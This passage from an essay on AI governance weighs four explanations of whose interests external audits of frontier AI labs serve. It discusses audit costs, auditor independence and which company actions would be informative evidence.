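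### One proposal, four explanations

External audits cost a lab money and require it to give up some secrecy, but they could also protect it from competition. Suppose a demanding audit costs $5 million a year, in line with the estimates by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues. A lab that spends $1 billion a year on research would pay 0.5 percent of its research budget, while a start-up that spends $20 million would pay 25 percent. A law that required the same audit of every developer would therefore favour the large lab.

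But most audit proposals apply only to frontier developers, which removes much of this advantage. If the labs' agenda drove these proposals, we would expect the labs to seek control of the audit process instead. Their rights to redact reports and limit assessors' access are consistent with that. However, METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence, and a company that wanted only good publicity would probably have picked a more lenient auditor.

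If these coalitions advanced the safety community's agenda, one would expect auditors to come from that community and look mainly for catastrophic risks. METR, Apollo Research and AVERI largely fit that description. Wei and colleagues warn that auditors can adopt industry's outlook when they attend the same events as the people they audit, which is a particular danger in such a small field.

Security agencies would prefer to run the tests themselves and classify the results. The Trump administration chose that approach for tests of hacking ability, but Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues wanted most auditors to be private.

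An audit in the public interest would have an auditor the lab did not choose and funding the lab did not control. The 2020 report recognised the funding problem and asked for a task force to study it. That counts in its favour, though a study was the least demanding thing it could have requested.

### Evidence that fits every answer

Much of the evidence in this debate is compatible with all four answers, or nearly all:

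- **Labs support safety tests.** Tests can improve a product, prevent a catastrophe, inform a security agency and protect the public.
- **The papers concentrate on cyberattacks and biological weapons.** The safety community and security agencies both worry about these, companies may prefer them to questions about current products, and the public would suffer from an attack.
- **Small developers are exempt.** An exemption could protect competition, or make a proposal easier to pass.
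- **A company opposes a bill.** It may want to avoid regulation, or the bill may be badly written.

Actions that put a company at a disadvantage are more informative, especially when the company could easily have avoided them. For example, a lab could publish the compute figures requested in the 2020 report before its rivals published theirs, or ask a hostile Senate committee to make audits compulsory and let somebody else choose the auditor. Either action would be hard to explain as advancing the companies' agenda.
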